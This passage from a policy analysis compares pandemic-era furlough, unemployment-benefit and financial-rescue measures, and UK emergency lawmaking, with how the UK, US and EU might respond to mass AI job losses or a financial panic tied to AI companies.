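The furlough scheme most likely lost 5.1% of its spending to error and fraud over its lifetime, within a range of 3.0% to 7.8%, according to HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (CJRS) final evaluation July 2023* (2023). That is roughly £3.5 billion of the £70 billion claimed. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reported a higher planning range of 5% to 10% in October 2020. Such estimates remain uncertain even years later. HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) shows the central estimate for all its pandemic schemes falling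 from 7.2% to 4.6%, then rising to 5.1%.

The US lost far more to fraud in its pandemic unemployment benefits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid (GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*). States had recovered $1.2 billion of it by May 2023. The Labor Department replied that GAO's method "likely overestimates" fraud but did not dispute that there was a great deal of it, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

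The gap in fraud between the two countries is bigger than these percentages suggest, because only the British figure includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. Speed can't fully explain the gap, since both countries made their first payments within about six weeks. Britain paid employers that were already registered with the tax authority, whereas the American benefit for the self-employed at first let people self-certify their past earnings. Delay didn't protect the American programmes. The National Employment Law Project's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* says that by the time these programmes were running, organised criminals had worked out how to exploit them.

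The £70 billion furlough scheme supported 11.7 million jobs and "directly protected" about 4 million of them, HMRC estimates. If the other 7.7 million would have survived anyway, the scheme cost about £17,500 for each job saved. It also kept an estimated 250,000 employers from closing permanently. The Treasury and HMRC were evaluating their own scheme, although outside economists reviewed a draft of the evaluation. In the evaluation, 82% of employers said that at least one furloughed worker had come back, but this is weak evidence of the scheme's success because a firm could say so even if it had lost most of its furloughed workers.

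American unemployment benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020, according to the Census Bureau. But they were poorly targeted, because with the flat $600 weekly supplement, well over half of eligible workers received more than they had earned in their jobs. The European Commission estimated that national support measures, including those financed by the EU's SURE loans, kept about 1.5 million people out of unemployment in 2020. No one knows how many of them would have lost their jobs if their governments had borrowed the money themselves.

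### A million office jobs in one quarter

Suppose that a million American office workers lose their jobs over three months because AI can do the work. The following assumptions are round numbers for illustration:

- each worker earned $1,500 a week
- each qualifies for $500 a week in benefits for 26 weeks, although rates vary a lot between states
- none of them finds work or stops looking during that time
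- two million other people are already claiming benefits
- the labour force is 170 million, and unemployment starts at 4.5%.

| | Per week | Over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $1.5 billion | $39 billion |
| Existing benefits, if everyone claims | $0.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Existing benefits, if a quarter claim | $0.125 billion | $3.25 billion |
| New $600 supplement for these workers only | $0.6 billion | $15.6 billion |
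| New $600 supplement for all three million claimants | $1.8 billion | $46.8 billion |

Existing law would therefore replace at most a third of the lost wages, without a new vote. The lower figure for benefits is based on a finding in *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) that nearly 75% of people do not apply for unemployment benefits. That is probably too pessimistic for laid-off office workers, because they usually have a good claim, while many other unemployed people left their last job voluntarily or have not worked long enough to qualify.

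Anything above $500 a week would need an Act of Congress. As the last two rows show, a supplement only for people who lost their jobs to AI would cost a third as much as one for everybody, but somebody would have to decide case by case whether AI was the reason. Employers may not know, or may have reasons to misreport the cause.

If Congress moved as fast as it did in 2020, some workers would receive the supplement about four weeks after senators introduced a bill. That timing is optimistic. In one week of March 2020, 3.3 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits, and the Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to none. In this example, about 77,000 people lose their jobs each week, which would be easy to miss among the roughly 200,000 Americans who file new claims in a normal week. In the recession that began in December 2007, which may be a better guide, Congress did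 not extend benefits until the end of June 2008.

British workers would lose a larger share of their income. Jobseeker's Allowance is a flat payment that lasts up to six months. Assuming it pays £95 a week, it would replace 12% of an office worker's £800 weekly wage. A million claimants would receive about £2.5 billion over 26 weeks, compared with £15 billion under the furlough scheme's terms. Universal Credit would help some of them, but not those with more than £16,000 in savings. Ministers would need a new Act to pay the difference. Judging by 2020, payments would start about 40 days after the announcement if Parliament cooperated.

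### Why furlough may suit AI job losses poorly

HMRC's furlough scheme let employees keep jobs that the pandemic had interrupted. A restaurant that closed in March 2020 would need its chef again when it reopened. Keeping the chef employed meant that the restaurant didn't have to recruit and the chef didn't have to look for work.

If an AI system has permanently taken over a claims handler's work, a furlough subsidy would pay the handler to wait for work that won't come back, when they might do better to retrain or apply elsewhere. It would also pay the employer for a position it had decided to abolish, and the handler would still be made redundant when the subsidy ended. Furlough also does nothing for people who were never hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the adjustment so far has come through reduced hiring.

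A short furlough may still be justified, because in the first weeks nobody would know which jobs had gone for good. Some employers would find that the AI made expensive mistakes and that they had dismissed people too soon. The market fall might also cause layoffs at sound companies that had lost access to credit and would need their staff again once lending resumed. A scheme that paid for two or three months, with employers covering a growing share, would help these employers without preserving obsolete jobs for long. It would also be less expensive than the UK scheme, which ran for 19 months.

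Ordinary unemployment benefits have a similar weakness, because they are meant to support people during a temporary gap between jobs. They may not do even that reliably. US claims have not risen in line with unemployment in 2026, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, and researchers attribute this partly to differences between state rules.

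### Benefits that grow automatically

Legislators could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance what happens when unemployment rises. Since 1970, US law has offered 13 or 20 extra weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but the thresholds are so strict that the extra weeks rarely become available, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions five times in 40 years. Jonathan Gruber, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News that better triggers would spare people the uncertainty and cost little more, "because Congress extends benefits anyway".

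A Senate bill from July 2025 would loosen the triggers. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, says 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits would become available when three-month average unemployment reached 5.5%, or when the national average rose 0.5 points above its lowest level of the previous year. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5% unemployment, 39 weeks at 7.5% and 52 weeks at 8.5%, all at federal expense.

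In the example above, a million job losses would raise unemployment by about 0.6 points, to 5.1%. That is below the 5.5% trigger but just enough to meet the trigger for a 0.5-point rise. If the losses were spread evenly over the quarter, the three-month average would have risen by only 0.4 points by the end of the quarter and would pass 0.5 a month later. Officials would publish that figure in the fifth month, before the first workers to lose their jobs ran out of benefits in about the seventh. But if one in six of the million had already found work, the trigger would not be met.

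Those triggers would make benefits last longer but not increase them. The 2025 bill would also raise benefits to 100% of lost wages, but only during public health emergencies "or other major disasters or emergencies". A wave of layoffs would not obviously qualify, so the size of workers' benefits might again depend on how a president described the layoffs.

In October 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden, released a successor bill. Their announcement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), presented it as preparation for AI job losses. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would make states replace at least 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. If that average was $1,400 a week, the office workers in the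 example would get at least $930 instead of $500. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would also pay people displaced by technological change for up to 26 more weeks while they retrained. This again raises the problem of proving why someone lost a job, which a trigger based on the unemployment rate avoids. The bill's jobseeker's allowance would probably do more for young people who cannot find a first job. The 2025 version paid $250 a week and covered people entering the labour force. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Democrats did not have a Senate majority.

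A US House bill would tax large AI companies at a rate that rose with the unemployment rate and spend the money on jobs in construction and care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Recruiting people for these jobs takes months. In the economic scenario, the tax would also rise while AI companies were losing value, so it might raise less than its sponsors expect and deepen the market fall. OpenAI has suggested cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds" (*20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*), but its summary of the idea does not define the thresholds.

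In November, by contrast, the Trump administration proposed requiring everyone who claims unemployment benefits to complete at least five job-search activities a week and report them before being paid, or meet an equivalent standard, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026). For the million workers in the example, state offices would have to record about five million activities a week, just as new claims were arriving.

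## How could governments stop a financial panic set off by AI?

Central banks can lend billions within hours, without waiting for a legislature to approve the money. That makes a financial panic easier to fight quickly than a sudden loss of wages, provided that the problem is a shortage of cash and the law allows the central bank to lend to those who need it. A panic that started with AI companies might not meet either condition.

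The Bank of England gave the main official warning in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. It put their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In a typical off-balance-sheet commitment, a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a cloud company promises to lease it for years. The loan appears in the builder's accounts, but the lenders rely on the cloud company's promise. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any one company has promised, or who would lose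 money if it stopped paying.

In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, with little effect on other markets. The Bank was not predicting a deeper fall, but was more worried about one because it would force investors with losses on AI shares to sell other assets, including government bonds, to pay down their debts.

### Falling shares, runaway trading and a failed supplier

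A fall in AI share prices does not have to cause a panic. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value in the dot-com crash between 2000 and 2002, and the banking system survived largely intact. The fall in American house prices after 2006 was much smaller but did far more harm, because banks and other heavily indebted firms had used short-term loans to finance mortgages. The risk of a panic therefore depends more on the borrowing behind AI than on share prices. The usual remedy for such a panic is to lend to sound firms that can't borrow elsewhere.

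AI systems could also disrupt trading itself. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones index down by about 9%, though the index recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. If many investors used trading agents built on the same AI model, those agents might all sell at the same moment. A loan would not help much. Traders would need a pause in trading long enough to find out whether a real event had caused the selling.

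A third danger is an outage at a technology company that many banks rely on. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025, customers of several British banks had trouble reaching their accounts. The banks had plenty of money, and a central bank loan could not have restored the service. Banks also depend on outside AI suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that third-party AI had reached 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026).

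One event could cause more than one of these problems. A cloud company that could no longer borrow might run out of money and switch off the servers that banks use.

### How fast governments acted in 2008 and 2010

| Action | Starting point | Legal power in place | Days | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nationalisation of Northern Rock | 18 February 2008: government introduces a bill | 21 February | 3 | New Act |
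| US loan to AIG | 12 September 2008: AIG reports an urgent need for cash | 16 September | 4 | Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act |
| US rescue fund | 20 September 2008: Treasury sends its request to Congress | 3 October | 13 | New Act |
| UK freeze of Landsbanki's assets | 7 October 2008: Iceland takes control of the bank | 8 October | 1 | Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 |
| EU rescue fund | 9 May 2010: Commission proposes a regulation | 11 May | 2 | Article 122 |

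AIG, a large American insurer, had guaranteed debts backed by risky mortgages, and its trading partners demanded cash as those debts lost value. According to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017), AIG thought on Friday 12 September that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion, but the figure passed $75 billion over the weekend. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used its power to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances" to approve an $85 billion loan. In return, the government was to receive 79.9% of the company, and AIG's chief executive lost his job.

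Starr, a large AIG shareholder, sued the government in 2011, seeking more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders. Section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest but did not mention taking shares. After a 37-day trial, the Court of Federal Claims held in 2015 that the government had taken the shares unlawfully. It awarded Starr nothing, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. In 2017 the appeals court threw out the finding of illegality, ruling that only AIG could bring the claim, and AIG's board had refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. Nearly ten years after the loan, no appeals court had decided whether the government could demand most of a company's shares in exchange for emergency credit.

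The Fed could not keep rescuing firms one at a time, so Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. His proposal was two and a half pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. Under one clause, quoted in Reason's *The Bailout and Judicial Review* (2008), his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law". Congress wrote a much longer bill that let judges set aside arbitrary decisions but block purchases in advance only on constitutional grounds. The House rejected it by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, as JURIST's *US House rejects financial rescue bill with judicial review provision* (2008) reported, and the Dow fell by about 7% that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version and President Bush signed it. The law kept court review, created a special inspector general and released the money in stages.

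Even this longer law gave the Treasury wide discretion. The U.S. Code defines the "troubled assets" that the fund could buy as mortgage-related assets or "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the secretary thought necessary for financial stability. Within two weeks, Paulson decided to buy shares in banks instead of mortgage assets. In December the Senate blocked a separate rescue for carmakers, and eight days later Bush announced that he would lend them money from the bank fund. That precedent would appeal to a president who wanted to save an AI company, but the power to make new purchases ended in October 2010.

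Britain passed its law faster, though it had already spent five months looking for a private buyer for Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in September 2007. The *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* let the Treasury transfer a bank's shares or business to the state or another company if the Treasury saw a serious threat to financial stability or had already supported the bank with public money. The Treasury could also disapply other statutes by order. The day after the Act became law, the Treasury used it to take over Northern Rock.

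Parliament had little time to examine the bill. The Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform regretted in its *Fifth Report* that the Treasury explained the bill's powers only at lunchtime on the day before the Lords began debating it. The Conservative MP John Redwood complained that MPs got only an hour to debate three amendments added by the Lords, one of which would have applied freedom of information law to Northern Rock. The Act had a sunset clause that stopped the Treasury from making new transfers after one year. This limit mattered because the government's assurances did not hold. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, told MPs that he had "no intention at present" of using the bill for any bank except Northern Rock, according to UK Parliament's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* (2008), but by October the Treasury had used it for three more.

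In October 2008 about 300,000 British savers had money in Icesave, an online brand of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. The Treasury feared that Iceland would protect its own savers and leave the British ones unpaid, so it froze Landsbanki's UK assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The order took effect ten minutes after ministers made it. Part 2 of the Act allows a freeze without any link to terrorism if the Treasury reasonably believes that a foreign government or someone living abroad has harmed, or is likely to harm, the UK economy, or has threatened British lives or property. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order within 28 days, and it can last up to two years. The freeze kept the assets in Britain, but it badly damaged relations with Iceland, partly because the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda. Ministers lifted it in June 2009.

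The same power could stop a failing foreign AI company from moving its money out of Britain. But a freezing order also forbids people, including customers, to pay the company, which would leave it with even less money to keep its servers running.

The EU faced a different panic in May 2010, when investors who had stopped lending to Greece began to doubt Portugal and Spain. Finance ministers met on Sunday 9 May, hoping to reach an agreement before Asian markets opened. They agreed to a €60 billion fund backed by the EU budget, using the part of Article 122 that allows help for a country in severe difficulties beyond its control. The EU budget could not safely support more, so euro-area governments promised up to €440 billion through a company set up outside the EU treaties. Critics pointed out that the treaties forbid one government to take on another's debts. In September 2011, Germany's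 constitutional court allowed the German government to participate but required a parliamentary committee to approve later guarantees. A permanent fund under a separate treaty opened in 2012. It lends to governments, so a European cloud company could not borrow from it.

### Emergency lending after the AIG rescue

Congress rewrote section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the text published by the Federal Reserve, at least five members of the Fed's board must now vote for a lending programme and the Treasury secretary must approve it. Borrowers must be solvent, unable to get adequate credit elsewhere, and able to provide enough security to protect taxpayers. The programme must also have "broad-based eligibility", so the Fed can't create one to save a single company. The Fed's regulations require at least five eligible borrowers. A programme has no fixed time limit, but the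 Fed must tell two committees of Congress within seven days who received help and why.

The Fed has still acted quickly under these limits. Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, failed on a Friday in March 2023, and by Sunday evening the Fed had announced a new lending programme for banks. In March 2020 it opened six programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* recounts, including two to buy the bonds of ordinary companies. Companies could sell bonds again soon after the announcement, before the Fed had bought any.

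The bond-buying programmes are the best precedent for responding to a fall in AI assets. If investors refused to buy any AI-related bonds, the Fed could offer to buy the bonds of every company with a sound credit rating. Lawyers might object that the law says emergency lending is for "providing liquidity to the financial system", but the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability* says that non-financial companies can be eligible. The offer would help Microsoft or Amazon through a few bad weeks, but a developer with no credit rating and large losses would probably not qualify.

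Congress has also restricted the government's power to guarantee bank debt. In 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt so that banks could keep borrowing. Under the U.S. Code (2011), officials need Congress's approval to do this again. If losses on AI loans froze bank lending over a weekend, officials could not promise a guarantee by Monday morning unless Congress approved it in time.

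If investors are forced to sell government bonds, as the Bank of England's report described, the Bank can buy them. It did this in September 2022, starting five days after a government budget announcement set off a crash that threatened pension funds. Since 2025 it has also had a standing arrangement to lend to pension funds and insurers against government bonds in a crisis. To support companies outside finance, it could again buy the short-term debt of large companies that were sound before the crisis, as it did on the Treasury's behalf in 2020. The European Central Bank also bought company bonds that year.

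### Taking over a failing bank

A panic over AI could bring down a bank that had lent too much to data centre builders. In 2008 the UK had only temporary powers to deal with failing banks, and the *Banking Bill explanatory note* says these were due to lapse in February 2009. The Banking Act 2009 replaced them on schedule. It lets the Bank of England sell a failing bank to a private buyer or transfer its business to a temporary "bridge bank", and it lets the Treasury nationalise the bank. The authorities can now also make a bank's shareholders and larger lenders absorb its losses.

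The Bank of England may use these powers if a bank is failing or likely to fail, nothing else is reasonably likely to save it, and intervening would serve the public interest better than ordinary insolvency. Parliament does not have to vote first. In March 2023 the Bank sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 before business opened on Monday, three days after the American parent failed. About 3,500 customers, many of them technology companies that needed their deposits to pay staff, kept their money. Owners can challenge a sale in court afterwards, but judges would be very unlikely to reverse one that depositors and buyers had already relied on.

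The EU has similar rules for banks, and in the US the FDIC can take control of a failed bank over a weekend. These regimes work because regulators have years of information about each bank, and banks have to prepare for their own failure. None of them covers an AI developer or a cloud company. Dodd-Frank has a separate procedure for other large financial firms, but a company must generally earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities to qualify.

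### Stopping the market

If AI agents made prices swing wildly, exchanges could act before any official did. American exchanges automatically halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. In the UK and the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This is the fastest safeguard, but it depends on someone at the firm noticing that its agents have gone wrong.

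The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, can suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days. With the president's agreement, it can close a whole exchange for up to 90 days. It can also issue emergency orders that change the trading rules for ten business days, and extend them to a total of 30 calendar days. A court can review the orders but can suspend them only if a panel of judges finds, after a hearing, that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require exchanges to suspend trading in particular shares.

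These powers suit a technical fault much better than a real loss of confidence. A ban on short selling (betting that a price will fall) would not help AI companies repay their bonds, for example. In September 2008 the SEC banned short selling in about 800 financial companies, and British regulators imposed a similar ban. Prices kept falling, and the shares became more expensive to trade. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, later said that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits. National regulators in the EU can also restrict short selling, and if they fail to deal with a cross-border threat, the EU markets authority can step in for up to three months at a time.

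### Overseeing the suppliers that banks share

After 2008, regulators knew a lot about banks but much less about the technology companies that banks increasingly relied on. The UK's regime for "critical third parties" began on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the supplier's services to the financial sector. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight reported five more designations on 17 November in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

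None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing power. The Treasury can add one to the list without a regulator's recommendation (HM Treasury, 2024), but it must first consult the company and then make public regulations. It expects the list to stay short.

The regulators can make rules for a designated supplier, demand information from it and order it to do or stop doing something. As a last resort, they can ban it from serving financial firms. That threat is not very credible in a crisis, because banks would lose the service immediately. The most useful rules for a supplier's collapse apply beforehand. A supplier must plan how banks would get their data back if it stopped providing a service. Such a plan gives a bank some chance of moving to another provider, though moving a payment system can take many months.

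The EU's version is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. EU regulators have designated 19 suppliers under it, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. These regulators can inspect a supplier and make recommendations, but cannot directly order it to follow them. If a supplier leaves a serious risk unresolved, though, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of it. British regulators have more direct power over suppliers, but the UK designated its first ones eight months after the EU did.

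Neither regime lets a regulator lend to a supplier or take it over, so a cloud company could still close even if regulators had found that it was in danger.

### If the failing company is not a bank

Suppose a cloud company used by several banks cannot refinance its debts. Its technology works, but within a week it will be unable to pay for electricity. The Fed could not design a loan for it alone, and the UK's bank resolution regime would not apply. A trading halt would stop its shares from falling for a few days but would not bring in any cash.

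Ordinary bankruptcy law would probably help more than any of the crisis powers. When an American company files under Chapter 11, its creditors must immediately stop collecting their debts, and the company can keep operating under a judge's supervision. New lenders can get priority over old ones. Bankruptcy courts can also move quickly when a company is losing value. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank, filed on 15 September 2008, and a judge approved the sale of its main American business to Barclays five days later. An AI developer could likewise sell its models and customer contracts to a competitor, although officials might object to some buyers on security or competition grounds.

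The main weakness of this approach is that the company might not find money for the first few weeks. Private lenders might fund a company with a good business and too much debt, but they might refuse in a general panic. The US Treasury no longer has the fund it used to keep General Motors and Chrysler going, so it would need a new law to provide the money. The 13 days it took to pass one in 2008 are a reasonable guide, but the company in this example would run out of cash in seven.

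A more encouraging example is Britain's response to the collapse of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company, in January 2018. The government paid an official liquidator to keep Carillion's services in schools, hospitals and prisons running until other companies took over. This cost about £150 million, without rescuing the shareholders, who lost everything. The same approach could work for a cloud company with its own British staff and data centres, but it would work much less well for a British subsidiary that relied on software and engineers in Seattle. If closing a British site threatened payments, ministers could also requisition the site under the Civil Contingencies Act, but for only 30 days at a time.

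An EU government would need the European Commission's approval before paying to rescue a company, because EU law generally bans state aid that distorts competition. The Commission can allow aid "to remedy a serious disturbance in the economy of a Member State", an exception it used for bank rescues in 2008, sometimes approving them within days. A single failing cloud company might not amount to such a disturbance. The Commission's separate rules for rescuing individual companies have normally allowed a loan of up to six months while the company prepares a restructuring plan or winds itself up. That should be long enough for banks to start moving to other providers. If a government pays without approval, the Commission can make the company return the money. Competitors can challenge an approval in the General Court, but their cases usually take years.

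A developer of frontier models would be the hardest case. It might be losing money even in good times, so a loan could just postpone its failure. Governments would have to decide whether customers needed that company or only a model of similar quality, which a competitor might supply the same day. A bank that lost one of several similar chatbots would be inconvenienced, but losing the only model it had tested for detecting fraud could cause serious problems for months.

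### Did discretion save the system or escape scrutiny?

AIG's case is the best evidence for giving central banks broad discretion. The company's need for cash more than quadrupled over one weekend, while Congress took 13 days to pass its rescue law. If the Fed had needed a vote before lending, AIG would almost certainly have gone bankrupt first. The Fed also lost nothing on its section 13(3) lending in the crisis and earned more than $30 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fed's last two chairs, Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell, opposed tighter limits, and Powell told Congress that the Fed needed to respond "flexibly and nimbly".

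The profit is weaker evidence than it looks. The loans were risky when the Fed made them, and borrowers could repay partly because governments were also supporting the whole financial system. The Fed's choices were also hard to predict. It helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, but let Lehman fail in September and saved AIG the next day. Officials said Lehman lacked enough security for a loan, which some economists still dispute. Lehman's failure badly frightened investors who had expected another rescue.

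Critics have a stronger case about what happened after the first emergency loan. In November 2008 the Fed financed a deal that paid AIG's trading partners, including Goldman Sachs and several foreign banks, in full for the debts that AIG had guaranteed. The public did not learn the partners' names until March 2009. Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who later chaired the House committee that oversees the Fed, argued that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to restrain emergency lending. The House twice passed bills with tighter limits, but they did not become law.

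Much of the scrutiny that Congress added would not have delayed the AIG loan, because audits and the report due to Congress within seven days come after the money has gone out. Publicity may deter companies from using a programme if it makes them look weak, so the Fed can publish borrowers' names after a delay. The ban on single-company rescues, however, could prevent a loan altogether. It is still easier to defend for AI companies than for AIG, because a cloud company can keep serving its customers during bankruptcy, whereas AIG's guarantees would have spread its losses to other financial firms almost immediately.

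An official who could rescue one AI company and refuse another would also have great influence over both. In 2026 the US government was already using export controls and procurement law against Anthropic, while its competitors faced no similar orders. A rescue fund with no published conditions would raise the same suspicions about the government's motives, with far more money at stake.

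## What did pandemic lawmaking show about speed and scrutiny?

In March 2020 the UK Parliament passed a 347-page emergency law in three sitting days, but ministers then locked England down under a different Act, with no vote beforehand. In the US, the Supreme Court stopped three large pandemic measures because the government had based them on statutes that did not clearly allow them. A government facing a sudden AI shock could likewise rush a new law through or stretch an old one to cover it.

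### Seven days to pass the Coronavirus Act

Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on Thursday 19 March. It went through all its Commons stages the following Monday, reached the Lords on Tuesday, and completed its remaining stages and received Royal Assent on Wednesday 25 March, according to New Law Journal. MPs had one day to debate 102 sections and 29 schedules, which ranged from registering retired nurses to providing the legal basis for the furlough scheme.

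The UK's Coronavirus Bill moved quickly partly because officials had started work on it years earlier. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* report traces it to a draft pandemic flu bill that followed Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a severe outbreak. Even so, the bill received Royal Assent seven weeks after ministers asked for plans for emergency legislation at a COBR meeting on 5 February 2020. Nobody had consulted Parliament about the earlier draft. The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the rush may have been justified, but recommended that governments show Parliament such contingency bills in advance.

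MPs improved the bill even though the Commons had only one day to consider it. After the Labour MP Naz Shah, supported by 100 MPs, raised concerns about religious burials, ministers agreed that councils must consider a dead person's beliefs before disposing of the body. They also agreed to let the Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the Act.

### Lockdown by regulation

The Coronavirus Act contained no power to lock England down. Ministers instead made regulations under Part 2A of the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984*, which Parliament had added in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. A practical reason was that the 1984 Act was already in force on 20 March, when COBR discussed tougher restrictions, while the coronavirus bill had not yet passed.

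But the bill gave Scottish and Northern Irish ministers powers equivalent to those in the 1984 Act. The Constitution Committee concluded that ministers could also have put forward an English lockdown power for MPs and peers to debate with this pandemic in mind. When Parliament approved the 2008 text, it may not have expected anyone to use it to confine healthy people to their homes.

Major restrictions under the 1984 Act normally need Parliament's approval before they start. A minister who declares that they consider the matter urgent can instead use the made affirmative procedure, which lets the rules start first. Parliament then has 28 days to approve them, not counting long recesses.

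Boris Johnson told people to stay at home on 23 March, but the regulations that made this compulsory took effect only on 26 March, the day after MPs left for Easter. The Commons approved them on 4 May and the Lords on 12 May, nearly seven weeks after the rules took effect. Parliament sat on the two days after Johnson's announcement, so it could have voted first if the government had finished writing the rules.

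### How Parliament scrutinised 582 sets of rules

Between January 2020 and March 2022, ministers laid 582 coronavirus-related statutory instruments, the usual form of delegated legislation in the UK, before Parliament. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) sorts them by procedure:

| Procedure | Parliament's role | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Made negative | Either House can annul the rule after it becomes law | 417 |
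| Made affirmative | The rule becomes law first, then lapses unless Parliament approves it | 118 |
| Draft affirmative | Parliament must approve the rule before it becomes law | 44 |
| Other | Varies | 3 |

Parliament had to approve only about 8% of the 582 rules before they became law. In 66 cases, a rule came into force before ministers had laid it before Parliament. By convention, ministers should lay a "made negative" rule at least 21 days before it takes effect, but they failed to do so for 228 of the 417 rules of this type. Ministers used the Coronavirus Act to make only 27 of the 582 rules.

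The totals somewhat overstate the problem, because many of the rules made technical changes to matters such as sick pay or company filings. The 100 instruments that ministers made under the 1984 Act's urgent procedure, including those that imposed the lockdowns, are a more serious concern.

The Constitution Committee found that ministers had not always needed the urgent procedure. The government first advised people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020, for example, but used the procedure five weeks later to make them compulsory on public transport. Ministers also replaced rules so quickly that Parliament debated the third set of amendments to the first lockdown after the fourth was already in force. Nobody had explained what would happen if either House voted against rules that ministers had since changed. MPs and peers could not amend the rules and had to accept or reject each set whole.

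The Inquiry reached similar conclusions four years later. It found that Scotland used the made affirmative procedure more than 120 times between March 2020 and February 2022, compared with once or twice a year before the pandemic.

Fox (2020), in *Building on the 'Brady amendment'*, noted growing concern by September 2020 that ministers were sidelining Parliament. Sir Graham Brady, a Conservative MP, proposed an amendment to require votes before national rules took effect. The Speaker did not select it, but the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised such votes "wherever possible" for significant national measures.

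England's second lockdown soon tested that promise. Johnson announced it on Saturday 31 October, MPs approved it by 516 votes to 38 on Wednesday 4 November, and it began the next day. The first lockdown had become law three days after it was announced, without a vote, while the second took five days with one. The vote therefore added at most two days, and probably less, since people and businesses needed some notice anyway.

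### What went wrong in the rush

Many of the rules contained mistakes. According to the Hansard Society, ministers had to correct one set of local restrictions on the same day they made it. They replaced a set of travel rules before it took effect because the copy the minister signed had a clerical error. Another set left 12 countries off the list of those whose vaccine certificates England would accept.

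The people who had to apply the rules often saw them too late to spot such problems. The Inquiry found that police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it came into force. Ministers amended one set of travel regulations 57 times. Prosecutors commented on several early drafts, but did so less as the pandemic went on.

Ministers also confused law with advice. In March 2020, Johnson said people could leave home for only four reasons, but the regulations allowed any "reasonable excuse". Government guidance told people in England to exercise no more than once a day, a limit that was not in the law.

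The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, reviewed the resulting charges. The CPS's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021* show that all 295 completed cases under the Coronavirus Act involved a wrong charge, as did 445 (21%) of 2,098 cases under the regulations. The Inquiry's later totals were 311 of 311 cases under the Act and 532 of 2,607 under the regulations. Courts had convicted people in 53 of the cases under the Act and later had to overturn the convictions.

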